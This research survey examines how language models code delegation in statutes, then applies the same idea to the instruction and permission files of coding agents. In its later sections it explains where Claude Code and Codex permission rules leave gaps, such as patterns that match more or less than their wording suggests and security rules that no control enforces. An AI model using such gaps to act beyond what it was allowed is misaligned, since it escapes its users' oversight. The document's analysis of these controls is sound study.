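Grammar rules depend on word lists written in advance, and trained classifiers need hundreds or thousands of labeled provisions. A language model can work from the written instructions that a human coder would get. A researcher who already has human labels can use them to fine-tune a model, and one who wants to rank laws can show a model two at a time and ask which leaves officials more discretion. Researchers often report high accuracy for these methods, but much of the evidence comes from models that are now several generations old, and some of the most impressive figures come only from comparing one model with another.

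### Putting the codebook in a prompt

Epstein and O'Halloran's coding rules, written for people, fit into a prompt almost unchanged. The prompt starts with the task (answer 1 if the provision delegates power and 0 if it doesn't) and the definition of a grant. It then gives examples of what counts, such as creating a new commission, running a demonstration project or extending discretionary authority that would otherwise expire. It also gives examples of what doesn't count, such as funding a program, requiring a report, hiring staff or moving authority between agencies without enlarging it. The provision goes at the end. A script repeats this for every provision in a law and adds up the 1s to get D, the number of grants.

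Many coding decisions depend on the exclusions in Epstein and O'Halloran's rules. The templates of Vannoni and colleagues counted "The Governor shall publish the deadline" as a delegation. Epstein and O'Halloran's rules exclude requirements to publish information, and a model can apply that exclusion to wordings that no template covers. The rules also settle some less obvious cases, such as audits, which they treat as a constraint on the audited agency and not a grant of authority to the auditors.

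A prompt can't fix a vague codebook. Two human coders might disagree about which of Franchino's overlapping approval types a provision belongs to, and the researcher would then notice the problem. A model will probably pick the same type most of the time, so its labels can look reliable even when the definitions are vague.

Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) ran into a related difficulty in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*. They sorted LOCUS, a collection of US city and county ordinances, by function into rules, process, enforcement, context and structural text such as headings. GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, assigned the labels, and the larger GPT-5.4 reviewed the most difficult 5.5%. GPT-5.4 kept 64,977 of these 108,889 labels (60%) and often changed "rules" to "process" or "enforcement".

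The larger, reviewing model is presumably the better coder, but it also had better instructions. The prompt for GPT-5.4-nano defined "rules" as text that imposes permissions, obligations or prohibitions, and "process" as text about administrative procedure and authority. "The director may waive the fee" fits both definitions. Only the reviewing model's prompt stated that delegated authority belongs under "process". The longer codebook may therefore explain some of the 40% disagreement, and the provisions it would affect are those that delegate authority.

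### How well models follow instructions

*PolicyKG* (2026) describes a system that turns institutions' written policies into structured rules. In one step, a model labels each rule as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, without having seen any labeled examples. The paper reports that Mistral 7B, a small open model, labeled 86.9% of the rules correctly. The last column of the table below is derived from the F1 scores for each label.

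| Human label | Rules | Correctly labeled | Times the model used the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 308 | 290 | 326 |
| Permission | 75 | 49 | 50 |
| Prohibition | 60 | 46 | 66 |

When the model labeled a rule as a permission, it was almost always right, but it found only two thirds of the permissions. It labeled 22 of the 26 missed permissions as obligations. It also reported 66 prohibitions when there were 60. If permissions count as grants and prohibitions as constraints, both errors make a text look more restrictive than it is, and the accuracy of 86.9% does not show this bias. *PolicyKG* attributes the missed permissions to the word "may", which can express permission or mere possibility.

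Three other open models of similar size did not perform significantly better or worse on the same prompt. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so a current large model would probably miss fewer permissions.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that sufficiently capable models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, even when the models worked from the original detailed codebooks. Weaker models did not always do so. Each model was compared with two groups of people, the paper's three authors and the original coders of the data, who in one case were six experts. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

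This is good evidence that a current model can replace a human coder in an agreement test, but weaker evidence that its counts are accurate, because an agreement rate doesn't show whether missed grants and false labels cancel out. Researchers who want a discretion score also need to check whether the errors raise or lower the counts.

*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) compared Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, with simple pattern matching for finding ambiguous passages in 20 Greek laws, including passages that leave matters for the executive to decide. The model found 312 passages and pattern matching found 214, mainly because the model also picked up circular references and contradictory clauses. For delegation to the executive, the two methods overlapped by more than 70%. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which method was right where they differed.

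### Labeling the statutes behind federal regulations

US agencies must cite the statutes that authorize their regulations. McLaughlin and Scacchi (2025), in *Introduction to the Nondelegation Project (Beta), Version 1.0*, collected these citations from the roughly 190,000-page Code of Federal Regulations. They then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each cited section of the US Code as a specific delegation, which tells an agency to carry out a precise regulatory task, or a general one, which gives it broad power to make rules. The model cost $0.75 per 1,000 calls, whereas doing this work by hand would have been prohibitively expensive.

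To choose a model, McLaughlin and Scacchi took 18 statutes from an article by the legal scholars Kristin Hickman and Amy Wildermuth and classified them by hand. Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o both scored 94%, and Gemini was much cheaper. The other three models in their results scored between 85% and 91%.

With 18 statutes, 94% means 17 correct and one wrong. The exact 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 73% to 99.9%, so the model could plausibly mislabel a quarter of all statutes. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would get at least 17 right about one time in ten. If all five models had that accuracy and made their mistakes independently, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one would get 17 or more right. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, since a single statute moves a score by 5.6 percentage points. The scores of 85% and 91% are impossible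 with 18 statutes (15, 16 and 17 correct give 83%, 89% and 94%), so they must include something else, perhaps repeated runs.

A much larger test would have added little work to a project of this size. If people had labeled 400 randomly chosen statutes and the model had matched 94% of their labels, the margin of error would have been about plus or minus two percentage points. McLaughlin and Scacchi checked every label in only one category, "no delegation", which was rare and covered statutes that fit neither of the other two categories.

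The definitions are also loose. Many statutes combine a broad power with specific tasks. McLaughlin and Scacchi first classified these as hybrids, then counted them as general to keep the exercise simple. Yet they define a specific delegation in their abstract as one with language that limits its scope in some way, which would cover many hybrids. In the longer of their two prompts, a statute is specific if it "explicitly instructs regulatory action" and general if it is a "broad statutory delegation". A law that orders an agency to issue whatever rules are necessary to protect the public fits both descriptions.

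Counting hybrids as general raises the share of general delegations, and the project's publisher has an interest in that share. The publisher is a law firm that campaigns on the issue, and in another report it argues for a stricter nondelegation standard, which would further limit Congress's ability to hand its lawmaking power to agencies (Pacific Legal Foundation, 2025). McLaughlin and Scacchi recommend the database as a way to find "problematic regulations" and the questionable statutes behind them. This interest doesn't make the labels wrong, but someone without a stake should test the treatment of hybrids by running the model again with hybrids counted as specific or kept as a separate category.

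Neither label measures discretion in Epstein and O'Halloran's sense. A general delegation may come with a dozen constraints, and the database doesn't record them.

### Fine-tuning on human labels

In fine-tuning, a program adjusts a model's internal weights until its output matches human labels on a set of examples. The model learns the coders' habits, including ones missing from the codebook. For some time this was clearly the better way to code legal texts. In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) report that their specialized model averaged 82% accuracy over a large set of legal classification tasks, compared with 62% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models follow a codebook much better. The gap has probably narrowed, but it may not have closed for delegation.

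Small fine-tuned models still have practical advantages. They are cheap to run on millions of sentences, and researchers can keep copies, so reproducing the labels doesn't depend on a company keeping its commercial model available. In *Delegation Across Democracies*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025) fine-tuned models such as LegalBERT, which had already been trained on legal texts, to find delegating provisions, and combined them with the pattern matching of the older rule-based tools. They tested the approach on landmark American laws and concluded that such models can identify delegating provisions with high accuracy even when computing power is limited.

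High accuracy is easy to achieve when grants are rare, as they were in Franchino's data, so the F1 for grants is more informative. But F1 can also mislead if a paper doesn't make clear which class it describes. The program in the earlier example found 40 of the 60 grants among 1,000 provisions and wrongly labeled 10 others as grants, so its F1 for grants was 0.73. It also correctly labeled 930 of the 940 non-grants and missed 20 grants, so its F1 for non-grants was 0.98. Common software can also report an average of the two weighted by class size, which is 0.97 here.

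A reader can often tell which F1 a paper reports by looking at precision. For a given precision p, F1 is highest when recall is perfect, and then it equals

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

If only 30% of the provisions that a model labels as grants are grants, its F1 for grants can't exceed 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. If a paper reports an F1 of 0.9 beside a precision of 0.3 for grants, the F1 must be for non-grants, or an average that non-grants dominate. An F1 of 0.9 for grants requires a precision of at least 0.82.

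Japanese statutes often leave details to lower-level law with a phrase such as "as prescribed by Cabinet Order". In *Toward Automatic Delegation Extraction in Japanese Law*, Fujita, Sawada and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to find the exact phrase in each sentence, using data from a legal publisher that had marked these phrases by hand. They report precision and recall separately, and both are high.

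| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE, with sentences split beforehand | 95.7 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| LUKE, without splitting | 97.6 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| BERT, with sentences split beforehand | 94.2 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 93.9 |

LUKE and BERT are encoders, which read a whole sentence at once and label parts of it. Llama 3.1, a much bigger model that generates text one piece at a time, did slightly worse. Japanese has no spaces between words, so the software sometimes cut the text in the middle of a phrase. Fujita and colleagues addressed this by first marking likely boundaries with a dictionary, which raised LUKE's recall by five points.

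These scores are partly due to how uniform the phrases are. The task was also easier than coding a whole statute book, because the data contain only provisions in which the publisher had found a delegation, so 29% of the 69,730 sentences contain a delegation phrase. In a text where only 6% of sentences do, there would be more chances for false labels and fewer for correct ones. LUKE's precision would then fall from 96% to about 77% in the worst case, where all its false labels are in sentences without a delegation phrase.

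The task also covers only one kind of grant. A power to issue detailed regulations counts, but a power to waive a fee or postpone a deadline counts only if the law mentions a lower-level order. Fine-tuning has no such clear lead when grants and constraints take many forms. Franchino and colleagues found that their grammar rules outperformed fine-tuned transformers on European laws.

### Ranking texts by paired comparison

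Human coders often find it easier to say which of two laws is more complex, or leaves officials more freedom, than to give each law a number. A statistical model can then turn many such choices into scores. The classic one is the Bradley–Terry model. If texts i and j have scores s_i and s_j, the probability that a coder picks i is

exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time, and a text one point ahead wins 73% of the time. The computer calculates the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

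Bussing, Howard and Lerner (2025), in *Can We Measure Legislative Complexity with LLMs?*, had people and language models compare sections of US laws in this way, and found "moderately high" agreement between the two. An earlier draft with the same title (Bussing, Howard and Lerner, 2024) describes the design in detail, though its figures may differ from the published ones. Researchers and students read pairs of sections of roughly equal length and picked the one that was easier to understand. Every pair included one of five "bridging texts", which ranged from very simple to very complex, so that all the sections had common points of reference. GPT-4 then compared the same pairs with the same instructions.

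Across 625 comparisons, people and GPT-4 responded to much the same features. Both tended to pick sections that a standard readability formula rated as easier and that had fewer references to the US Code. Word length and word rarity also strongly predicted both sets of choices, but the draft's coefficients, taken at face value, mean that sections with longer and rarer words seemed easier, the opposite of what one would expect. People and GPT-4 differed on delegation: GPT-4's odds of picking a section as the easier one were about 1.8 times as high if it delegated authority to an agency, with reading ease and references held constant (a coefficient of 0.591). For people the coefficient was 0.132, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

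This matters because political scientists have long asked whether legislators delegate more when an issue is complex. If GPT-4 measures complexity, it will rate laws that delegate as simpler than people do, and the relationship will look weaker than it is or even reversed. Good overall agreement with human coders does not prevent this bias, because the error is correlated with delegation.

Bussing and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare random pairs from a larger pool, without bridging texts. Over 22,425 comparisons, its choices had almost no relationship to any feature of the text. They conclude that comparisons need such anchors. That may be right, but the pool also contained sections of more varied length, and it isn't clear why anchors should matter this much. Word length should help predict which of two texts is easier even when both are chosen at random, yet its coefficient dropped from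 2.6 to 0.02, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

### LOCUS and "enforcement discretion"

Peskoff and colleagues used paired comparisons on a far larger scale and with a much newer model. They scored ordinances on four dimensions, including one they call enforcement discretion. For each dimension, GPT-5.4-nano judged 200,000 pairs from a sample of 10,000 ordinances, so each ordinance appeared in 40 comparisons on average. The model received a definition of the dimension and the two texts, and answered A, B or tie.

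Language models sometimes favor whichever text comes first, so the researchers had the model judge every pair in both orders. If the model picks the first text both times, each ordinance gets one win and the preference cancels out. The researchers then ran the results through TrueSkill, an algorithm that Microsoft researchers developed to rate players of online games. TrueSkill estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every match. A win against a high-rated opponent raises the skill estimate more than a win against a low-rated one.

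Comparing all 2.2 million pieces of text in the released collection this way would have been expensive, so Peskoff and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small encoder, to predict an ordinance's TrueSkill score from its text. They used 8,000 of the scored ordinances for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. On the test ordinances, ModernBERT's predictions correlated with the TrueSkill scores at 0.82 to 0.94, depending on the dimension.

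These correlations show that ModernBERT reproduces GPT-5.4-nano's judgments well. They don't measure whether those judgments are correct, because GPT-5.4-nano's own choices produced the scores in the test set. If it had tended to pick the longer ordinance, the TrueSkill scores would mostly measure length, ModernBERT would easily learn to estimate length, and the correlation would be excellent. Judging each pair in both orders wouldn't reveal the problem, since the longer text would win both times.

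Some human validation of GPT-5.4-nano would not automatically validate ModernBERT, which copies its scores. If GPT-5.4-nano's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with lawyers' scores and 0.9 with ModernBERT's predictions, the correlation between ModernBERT's predictions and the lawyers' scores could be anything from 0.07 to 0.83. Peskoff and colleagues don't present their figures as agreement with people, and they would like lawyers and judges to evaluate the function labels. For the discretion scores, lawyers could judge a few hundred of the same pairs, as the human coders did for legislative complexity.

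Enforcement discretion also differs from the discretion that Epstein and O'Halloran measured. The prompt defines it by both how many people a law exposes to enforcement and how freely officials can choose whom to act against and how. Laws that don't act on private parties get the lowest scores, so an ordinance that lets a city manager sign contracts without limit would rank at the bottom, although Epstein and O'Halloran count the ability to enter into contracts as a grant. A vague nuisance law that many residents break would rank near the top.

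A ranking has no natural zero. Peskoff and colleagues express scores in standard deviations from the average ordinance, so a score of zero means average discretion, not an absence of discretion. Ratios of such scores therefore have no fixed meaning. For example, Peskoff and colleagues report that Florida's local law is more than twice as opaque as any other state's. If that compares average scores, the ratio would change with a different sample of ordinances, even if every text stayed the same. A researcher also can't recover the number of grants or the types of constraint from a ranking, so the ranking can't supply the inputs for the discretion formula.

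### Treaties with expert scores

*Measuring the Depth of Trade Agreements with Large Language Models* (Cortina Escudero and Dür, 2026) compares model-generated scores with human ones. The depth of an agreement is the extent to which it restrains what states can do, so it resembles a constraint score for governments. Cortina Escudero and Dür gave the full texts of hundreds of agreements to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, and used it to generate several new measures of depth. They report that these measures closely reproduce the experts' ranking in DESTA, an existing dataset of hand-coded depth indices.

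That is a much better test than comparing a model with its own copy, although it may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. DESTA is widely used, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of these agreements, or even their scores. Agreements signed after the model's training ended would make a cleaner test.

Where the model's scores differ from the experts', Cortina Escudero and Dür suggest that the model may be capturing aspects of depth that the manual coding left out. The model may also be wrong about those agreements. Determining which explanation is right requires reading the clauses of the treaties where the scores differ.

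## What AI agent instruction and permission files contain

Researchers have mostly collected the configurations of coding agents, which write, test and change software. These agents' instruction files are easy to collect because developers often keep them in the project's repository, the folder that holds the code and its history, and many repositories are public on GitHub. The files are harder to classify than statutes because they follow no common drafting conventions and much of their text describes the project without instructing the agent.

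### How agents load instruction files

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that most coding agents look for an instruction file in the project folder at the start of a session. They add its text to the prompt, where it stays until the session ends. The text influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change the permissions that the surrounding software enforces.

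Most agents read AGENTS.md. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads CLAUDE.md, and since September 18, 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md. In October 2026, Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (a rough sign of popularity) and found one or both files in 26.3% of them. Of the 2,388 repositories with both, only 598 kept separate content in each. In most of the others, CLAUDE.md just pointed to AGENTS.md, so a program that follows the pointer and also reads AGENTS.md would count every provision twice.

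Large projects can have additional instruction files in their subfolders. Under the AGENTS.md convention, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence. Claude Code instead combines the files, so the model may see conflicting instructions. Dos Santos and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that the model may then pick one arbitrarily. Zarzycki read only the files in each project's top folder, so the census leaves out any extra authority or limits that subfolder files set for part of a project.

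### Who writes them

Coding agents often write the first draft of their own instruction files. Many have a command, usually `/init`, that makes the model inspect the repository and produce the file. According to dos Santos and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's prompt for its coding agent, Codex, calls for the project's structure, its build and test commands, coding conventions, testing guidelines and requirements for pull requests (proposed changes that somebody reviews before accepting them). That list doesn't include what the agent may do without approval, which may be one reason many files contain little about it.

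Zarzycki looked for traces of such drafting. About 16% of projects' instructions matched the signature of an `/init` command, and 17.7% first appeared in a change that carried a coding agent's mark. Including text inserted by other software and paragraphs shared between projects brings the total to 33.1%. The true share of files with machine-written text could well be higher, since some tools leave no signature and some projects forbid agents to sign their work. A trace also doesn't show how much of the file the agent wrote. People or agents later edited 81.8% of the instructions.

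Those edits mostly make the files longer. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every agent studied. If a developer adds ten lines about the project's architecture, P rises and the delegation ratio, D/P, falls, although the agent has as much authority as before.

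### What researchers have coded

Most researchers who coded these files wanted to know which software topics they cover. For example, *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2025) sorted section titles into subjects such as architecture and testing. The table compares its method with those of the three other studies.

| Study | Texts | What they coded | Who or what coded it | Check |
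|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 332 files, sampled from 2,303 in 1,925 repositories | 16 topics, present or absent in each file | Two people, with a third to settle disagreements; then GPT-5 | People agreed on 80.3% of labels; GPT-5's F1 was 0.79 |
| Santos and colleagues | 328 Claude Code files from 100 repositories | 2,492 section titles | One author | Two other authors confirmed the result; no agreement figure |
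| dos Santos and colleagues | 100 files, one per project | Six kinds of configuration mistake | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for four kinds, fixed thresholds for two | One author reviewed the results; the model's precision was 57% to 93% |
| Zarzycki | 6,578 files | 341,852 statements | Claude Haiku, with Claude Sonnet on a sample | The author coded 60 statements without seeing the models' labels |

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues took their files from repositories with at least five stars in AIDev, a dataset of repositories to which coding agents had contributed. Testing was the most common topic, appearing in 75.9% of the hand-coded files, followed by implementation details and architecture. Only 24.1% had instructions about the agent's role and behavior, and 14.8% mentioned security.

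These two percentages don't measure how many files limit the agent. A line like "Ask before you push to the main branch" probably belongs under "development process". That topic appears in 65.1% of files and also covers the format of commit messages (the notes that describe each change). A security section may only explain how the product's login system works. Because the coders labeled whole files, a single sentence on a topic counts as much as three pages.

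GPT-5 did well on the common topics but badly on the agent's role and behavior, the topic closest to authority, where its recall was 0.86 but its precision was only 0.33. People had found this topic in 80 files, so GPT-5 must have found about 69 of them and applied the label to roughly 210 files in total. That is 63% of all files, compared with 24% when people did the labeling. For security, the same calculation gives 24%, compared with 15%. The overall F1 was still 0.79 because most of the labels behind it concern topics such as testing and architecture.

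Santos and colleagues' results are even less informative about authority because they coded only section titles. If a section called "Testing" forbids the agent to delete failing tests, it counts only as testing. They found architecture in 72.6% of files. They found 4,724 repositories through GitHub's search in August 2025 and kept the 100 most popular English-language applications. These projects supplied 328 files, so projects with many files weigh more heavily in the percentages.

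Dos Santos and colleagues looked for several kinds of mistakes, including contradictory instructions, which directly affect scoring. In one file, two sections gave different folders for new components. If a contradiction like this concerned authority, a coder who read one line at a time would count a grant and a prohibition for the same action without noticing the conflict. The model flagged contradictions in 28 of the 100 files, and the reviewing author confirmed 16. Nobody checked the files it didn't flag, so the true number could be higher. Their headline figures also include false positives. For example, they report that 62% of files repeat rules that automatic style checkers already enforce, but the author confirmed only 58 of those 62 cases.

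### How much of the text sets limits

Zarzycki comes closest to an answer because the study coded each claim or instruction separately, recording whether it was binding and whether it prohibited something. In an average repository, 52.6% of statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as lists of commands. Prohibitions made up 15.8% of directives, which range from mandatory rules to permissions. If directives and rules are roughly the same set, prohibitions account for about 8% of all statements.

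The share that limits the agent's authority must be even smaller, since many prohibitions concern the code the agent writes, such as a ban on trivial tests. But 77.8% of repositories prohibited something, and 79.3% had at least one rule about the agent's own behavior. So a coder will find relevant provisions in most instruction files, but they will be about as rare within each file as grants were in the European laws Franchino studied.

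These figures depend on the labels the models assigned. Excluding references, Zarzycki's own labels matched the models' in 82% to 83% of cases on whether a statement was a rule or a description. That comparison covered fewer than 50 statements, so the true rate could be from about 70% to 91%. Zarzycki and the models agreed on the subject area only 43% to 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus agreed with each other far more (a kappa of 0.76 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The division into rules and descriptions therefore seems usable, but I would not rely on the subject-area percentages.

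Zarzycki also applied the 16 topics from *Agent READMEs* to the newer files. After a correction for the model's errors, 71% had instructions about the agent's role and behavior, compared with 22% of the older AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files that people had coded. Developers may have started writing more of these instructions within a year, but popular projects may also differ from the AIDev repositories, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

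### Allow, ask and deny rules

Permission files have a much stricter format than instruction files. In Claude Code, each rule names a tool and can add a pattern in parentheses. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets the agent use the tool without approval, an ask rule makes the software ask the user first, and a deny rule blocks the action. `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, so a deny rule for `Bash(git push *)` blocks commands that begin with "git push".

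The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority, so if one rule denies `Bash(aws *)` and another allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, the agent can't run `aws s3 ls`.

Small differences in a pattern can change what it covers. The asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. `Bash(ls *)` covers the command `ls` with anything after it, while `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also covers `lsof`, a different program. What a pattern covers can also depend on whether it is an allow or deny rule. As an allow rule, `Read(src/**)` applies only to the `src` folder directly inside the current one, but as a deny rule it applies to `src` folders at any depth. A rule such as `Write(docs/**)` looks valid but matches nothing, because Claude Code checks file changes against `Edit` rules. A coding model that relies on the wording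 alone will get such cases wrong.

An appendix to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study, includes a complete permission file. Its five allow rules let the agent run any shell command and read or edit any file. Its 11 deny rules block web tools, a few download commands, and access to certain private files such as login keys. More than two thirds of the rules are prohibitions, but the agent can still do nearly everything on the computer that they don't mention, so counting allow and deny rules is a poor way to measure how much freedom it has.

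Codex has a similar system with different names.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | Allow, ask, deny | Allow, prompt, forbidden |
| If several rules match | Deny, then ask, then allow | The most restrictive applies |
| How a command rule matches | A text pattern with asterisks | The command's opening words, with alternatives allowed |
| Setting that turns off approval | `bypassPermissions` mode | `approval_policy` set to `never` |

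In Codex, "allow" lets a command run without asking the user and, OpenAI states, outside the sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a program can reach. "Allow" is also the default, so a rule that names a command but gives no decision allows that command.

### Modes and defaults

A permission mode sets what happens when no rule matches. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves most actions that could change something. In `acceptEdits` mode, the agent can edit files in the project without asking. In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default on several of its plans, a separate classifier reviews actions in place of the user. `bypassPermissions` skips the approval prompts, although Anthropic notes that deny rules still apply. Changing the mode can therefore give an agent more freedom than adding dozens of allow rules.

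In Codex, the approval policy determines when the agent asks for approval, and the sandbox mode determines what it can access. The default approval policy in OpenAI's sample configuration is `on-request`, under which the model decides when to ask. The sandbox can be read-only, limited to the project's workspace, or turned off. In workspace mode, commands have no network access unless the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

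An agent with an empty permission file still has some authority. In every mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, without asking. Anyone who scores a permission file has to include these defaults, which can change with a new software version even if the file stays the same.

### Which file takes precedence

Anthropic lists five levels of settings for Claude Code, from highest to lowest:

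1. Managed settings, which an organization deploys to its staff
2. Settings that a user passes on the command line for one session
3. Local project settings, which belong to one person in one project
4. Shared project settings, which a team stores in the repository
5. User settings, which apply to all of one person's projects

A setting with a single value, such as the permission mode, takes its value from the highest-ranking level that sets it. Lists of rules from different levels are mostly merged. If a user's own file denies `git push` and the team's shared file allows it, both rules are in force and the denial takes precedence, even though the team's file ranks higher. So a coder should merge the rules from all levels before working out what they permit.

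Claude Code writes some of these rules itself. When it asks for approval to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code then saves an allow rule in the local project settings. Many grants probably come about this way.

Codex also has user and project files. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex loads a project's file only after the user has marked the project as trusted. Administrators can also enforce restrictive command rules.

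### Studies of permission files

There is less research on permission files. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) found deny lists in 24,453 public repositories for Claude Code, 1,253 for OpenCode and only 142 for Codex, which added rules for shell commands more recently. The study then tested a random 1,000 of the Claude Code repositories. It examines whether deny lists work, so it doesn't show how much authority the matching allow lists gave.

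*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined whether Claude Code's built-in controls could fully enforce each security rule in a sample of CLAUDE.md files. Yan extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "only" from 481 public files. Claude Sonnet 5 classified 870 of them (19%) as security rules, meaning that a violation could, for example, expose data, interrupt a system or bypass a required approval. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no permission rule can fully enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none inspects the content of a commit.

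Under the strictest standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control. The model's labels gave 16.6%, because the model often counted a control as a match when it covered the right command but not the condition attached to it. Two security practitioners independently labeled a sample of 180 items and agreed on 111 of the 115 that both considered security rules, so the lower figure is fairly credible. Yan's keyword search missed about a third of the security rules in a set of 50 files that a practitioner read in full, so the result covers only rules with typical wording.

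Most of the limits in instruction files couldn't be written in a permission file, so a researcher who scores only permission files will miss them. Yan didn't check whether the projects had switched on the controls that do exist.

The nearest precedent for scoring an agent from its files is *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which uses an agent's orchestration code, the code that connects a language model to its tools and controls when it runs. The method scores this code on the agent's impact and on the oversight that people have over it, without running the agent. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents. Impact and oversight correspond loosely to grants and constraints, but the method rates features of the whole system and doesn't count provisions. It also needs access to the code, which a configuration file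 doesn't provide.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests the simpler approach of using permission settings to compare repositories that give agents high autonomy with those that supervise them closely. A researcher would need only the permission mode for this comparison, but public files are a poor source for that setting.

### What public repositories leave out

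Claude Code ignores `bypassPermissions` in both shared and local project settings, so users have to set it elsewhere. It saves approvals for shell commands in the local settings file, which is normally kept out of the repository. User settings are stored in the user's home folder. *One Goal, Many Commands* left out two other agents, Copilot CLI and Antigravity, because their users keep deny lists in the home folder or type them on the command line. Published lists omit settings kept outside the repository, so the paper's claim that these lists reflect how people really use agents is hard to accept, at least for permissions as a whole.

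Anthropic has data on some of the personal settings that shared project files leave out. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that amount to nearly the same, such as permission to run any Python program. If these are shares of all users, hardly anyone who wrote such a rule kept it narrow. Shared project files alone would make agents look more restricted than these figures show. Some developers publish their personal settings in repositories known as dotfiles, which would supply some of the missing data, though these developers may not be typical.

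Project repositories don't contain an organization's managed settings, which reach employees' computers through an administrator's console or device management software. They also don't contain the vendor's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any instruction file. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, which may contain grants and limits that apply to every user. A score based only on repository files omits any such grants and limits.

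Agents that answer customers, process invoices or book travel are largely absent from these studies, because the companies that run them have little reason to publish their instructions on GitHub. The files are also unevenly spread across software projects. Zarzycki found that 27.9% of projects with instruction files were about language models or agents, compared with 13.3% of similar projects without them. Adoption was 59.6% among the 89 most popular repositories and 23.2% in the least popular group.

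The choice of sample can change results considerably. More than half of the repositories in Yan's main sample had no stars. In that sample, 16.6% of security rules had a matching control, compared with 25.1% when Yan ran the same classifier on the Claude Code files from *Agent READMEs*. Both figures are probably too high because of the classifier's errors, but the difference presumably comes from the files, since the method was the same.

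A company that scores its own agents can avoid much of this problem because it deploys the managed settings and can collect its employees' files. In Claude Code, the `/status` command lists the settings files a session has loaded but doesn't show which file supplied each setting.

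## Coding and scoring one agent configuration step by step

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a statutory discretion score for an AI agent's configuration. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites Epstein and O'Halloran's book, but it is about whether AI systems should take on governance tasks. Researchers who score agents mostly rate features of the system. Cihon and colleagues had three people rate ten AutoGen applications on five attributes, such as which actions the agent can take and how often it consults a person. *MI9* (2025) gives an agent 0 to 3 points on criteria such as planning and goal management. *KYA* (2026) adds up points for an agent's tools, data and oversight, and the largest item in its worked example is 30 points for running autonomously.

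The example below therefore uses an invented configuration and codebook, so its numbers illustrate how the score behaves but don't measure how free real agents are.

### An invented configuration

Suppose Claude Code works in manual mode on the software of a small online shop, and the user approves most changes. The configuration consists of an AGENTS.md file, a permission file that the team shares, and another that the developer uses for all projects. The table lists every provision with its final label.

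| No. | Provision | Label |
|---|---|---|
| | *AGENTS.md* | |
| 1 | The shop is written in Python. | Information |
| 2 | The payment service reports failed charges to finance every night. | Information |
| 3 | Run the tests before every commit. | Constraint: procedure |
| 4 | You must ask before deleting files. | Constraint: prior approval |
| 5 | Get approval before changing anything in `payments/`. | Constraint: prior approval |
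| 6 | Never edit `migrations/` … | Constraint: protected resource |
| 7 | … or push to the main branch. | Constraint: prohibited action |
| 8 | You may update packages without asking. | Grant |
| 9 | Feel free to refactor the test code. | Grant |
| 10 | Add new features to the changelog. | Duty |
| 11 | Write a comment for every public function. | Duty |
| | *Team's permission file* | |
| 12 | Allow `Bash(pytest *)` (runs tests) | Grant |
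| 13 | Allow `Bash(black *)` (formats code) | Grant |
| 14 | Allow `Bash(git commit *)` | Grant |
| 15 | Allow `Edit(src/**)` | Grant |
| 16 | Ask `Bash(git push *)` | Constraint: prior approval |
| 17 | Ask `Bash(./deploy.sh *)` | Constraint: prior approval |
| 18 | Deny `Bash(curl *)` (downloads files) | Constraint: prohibited action |
| 19 | Deny `WebFetch` | Constraint: prohibited action |
| 20 | Deny `Read(.env)` (holds passwords) | Constraint: protected resource |
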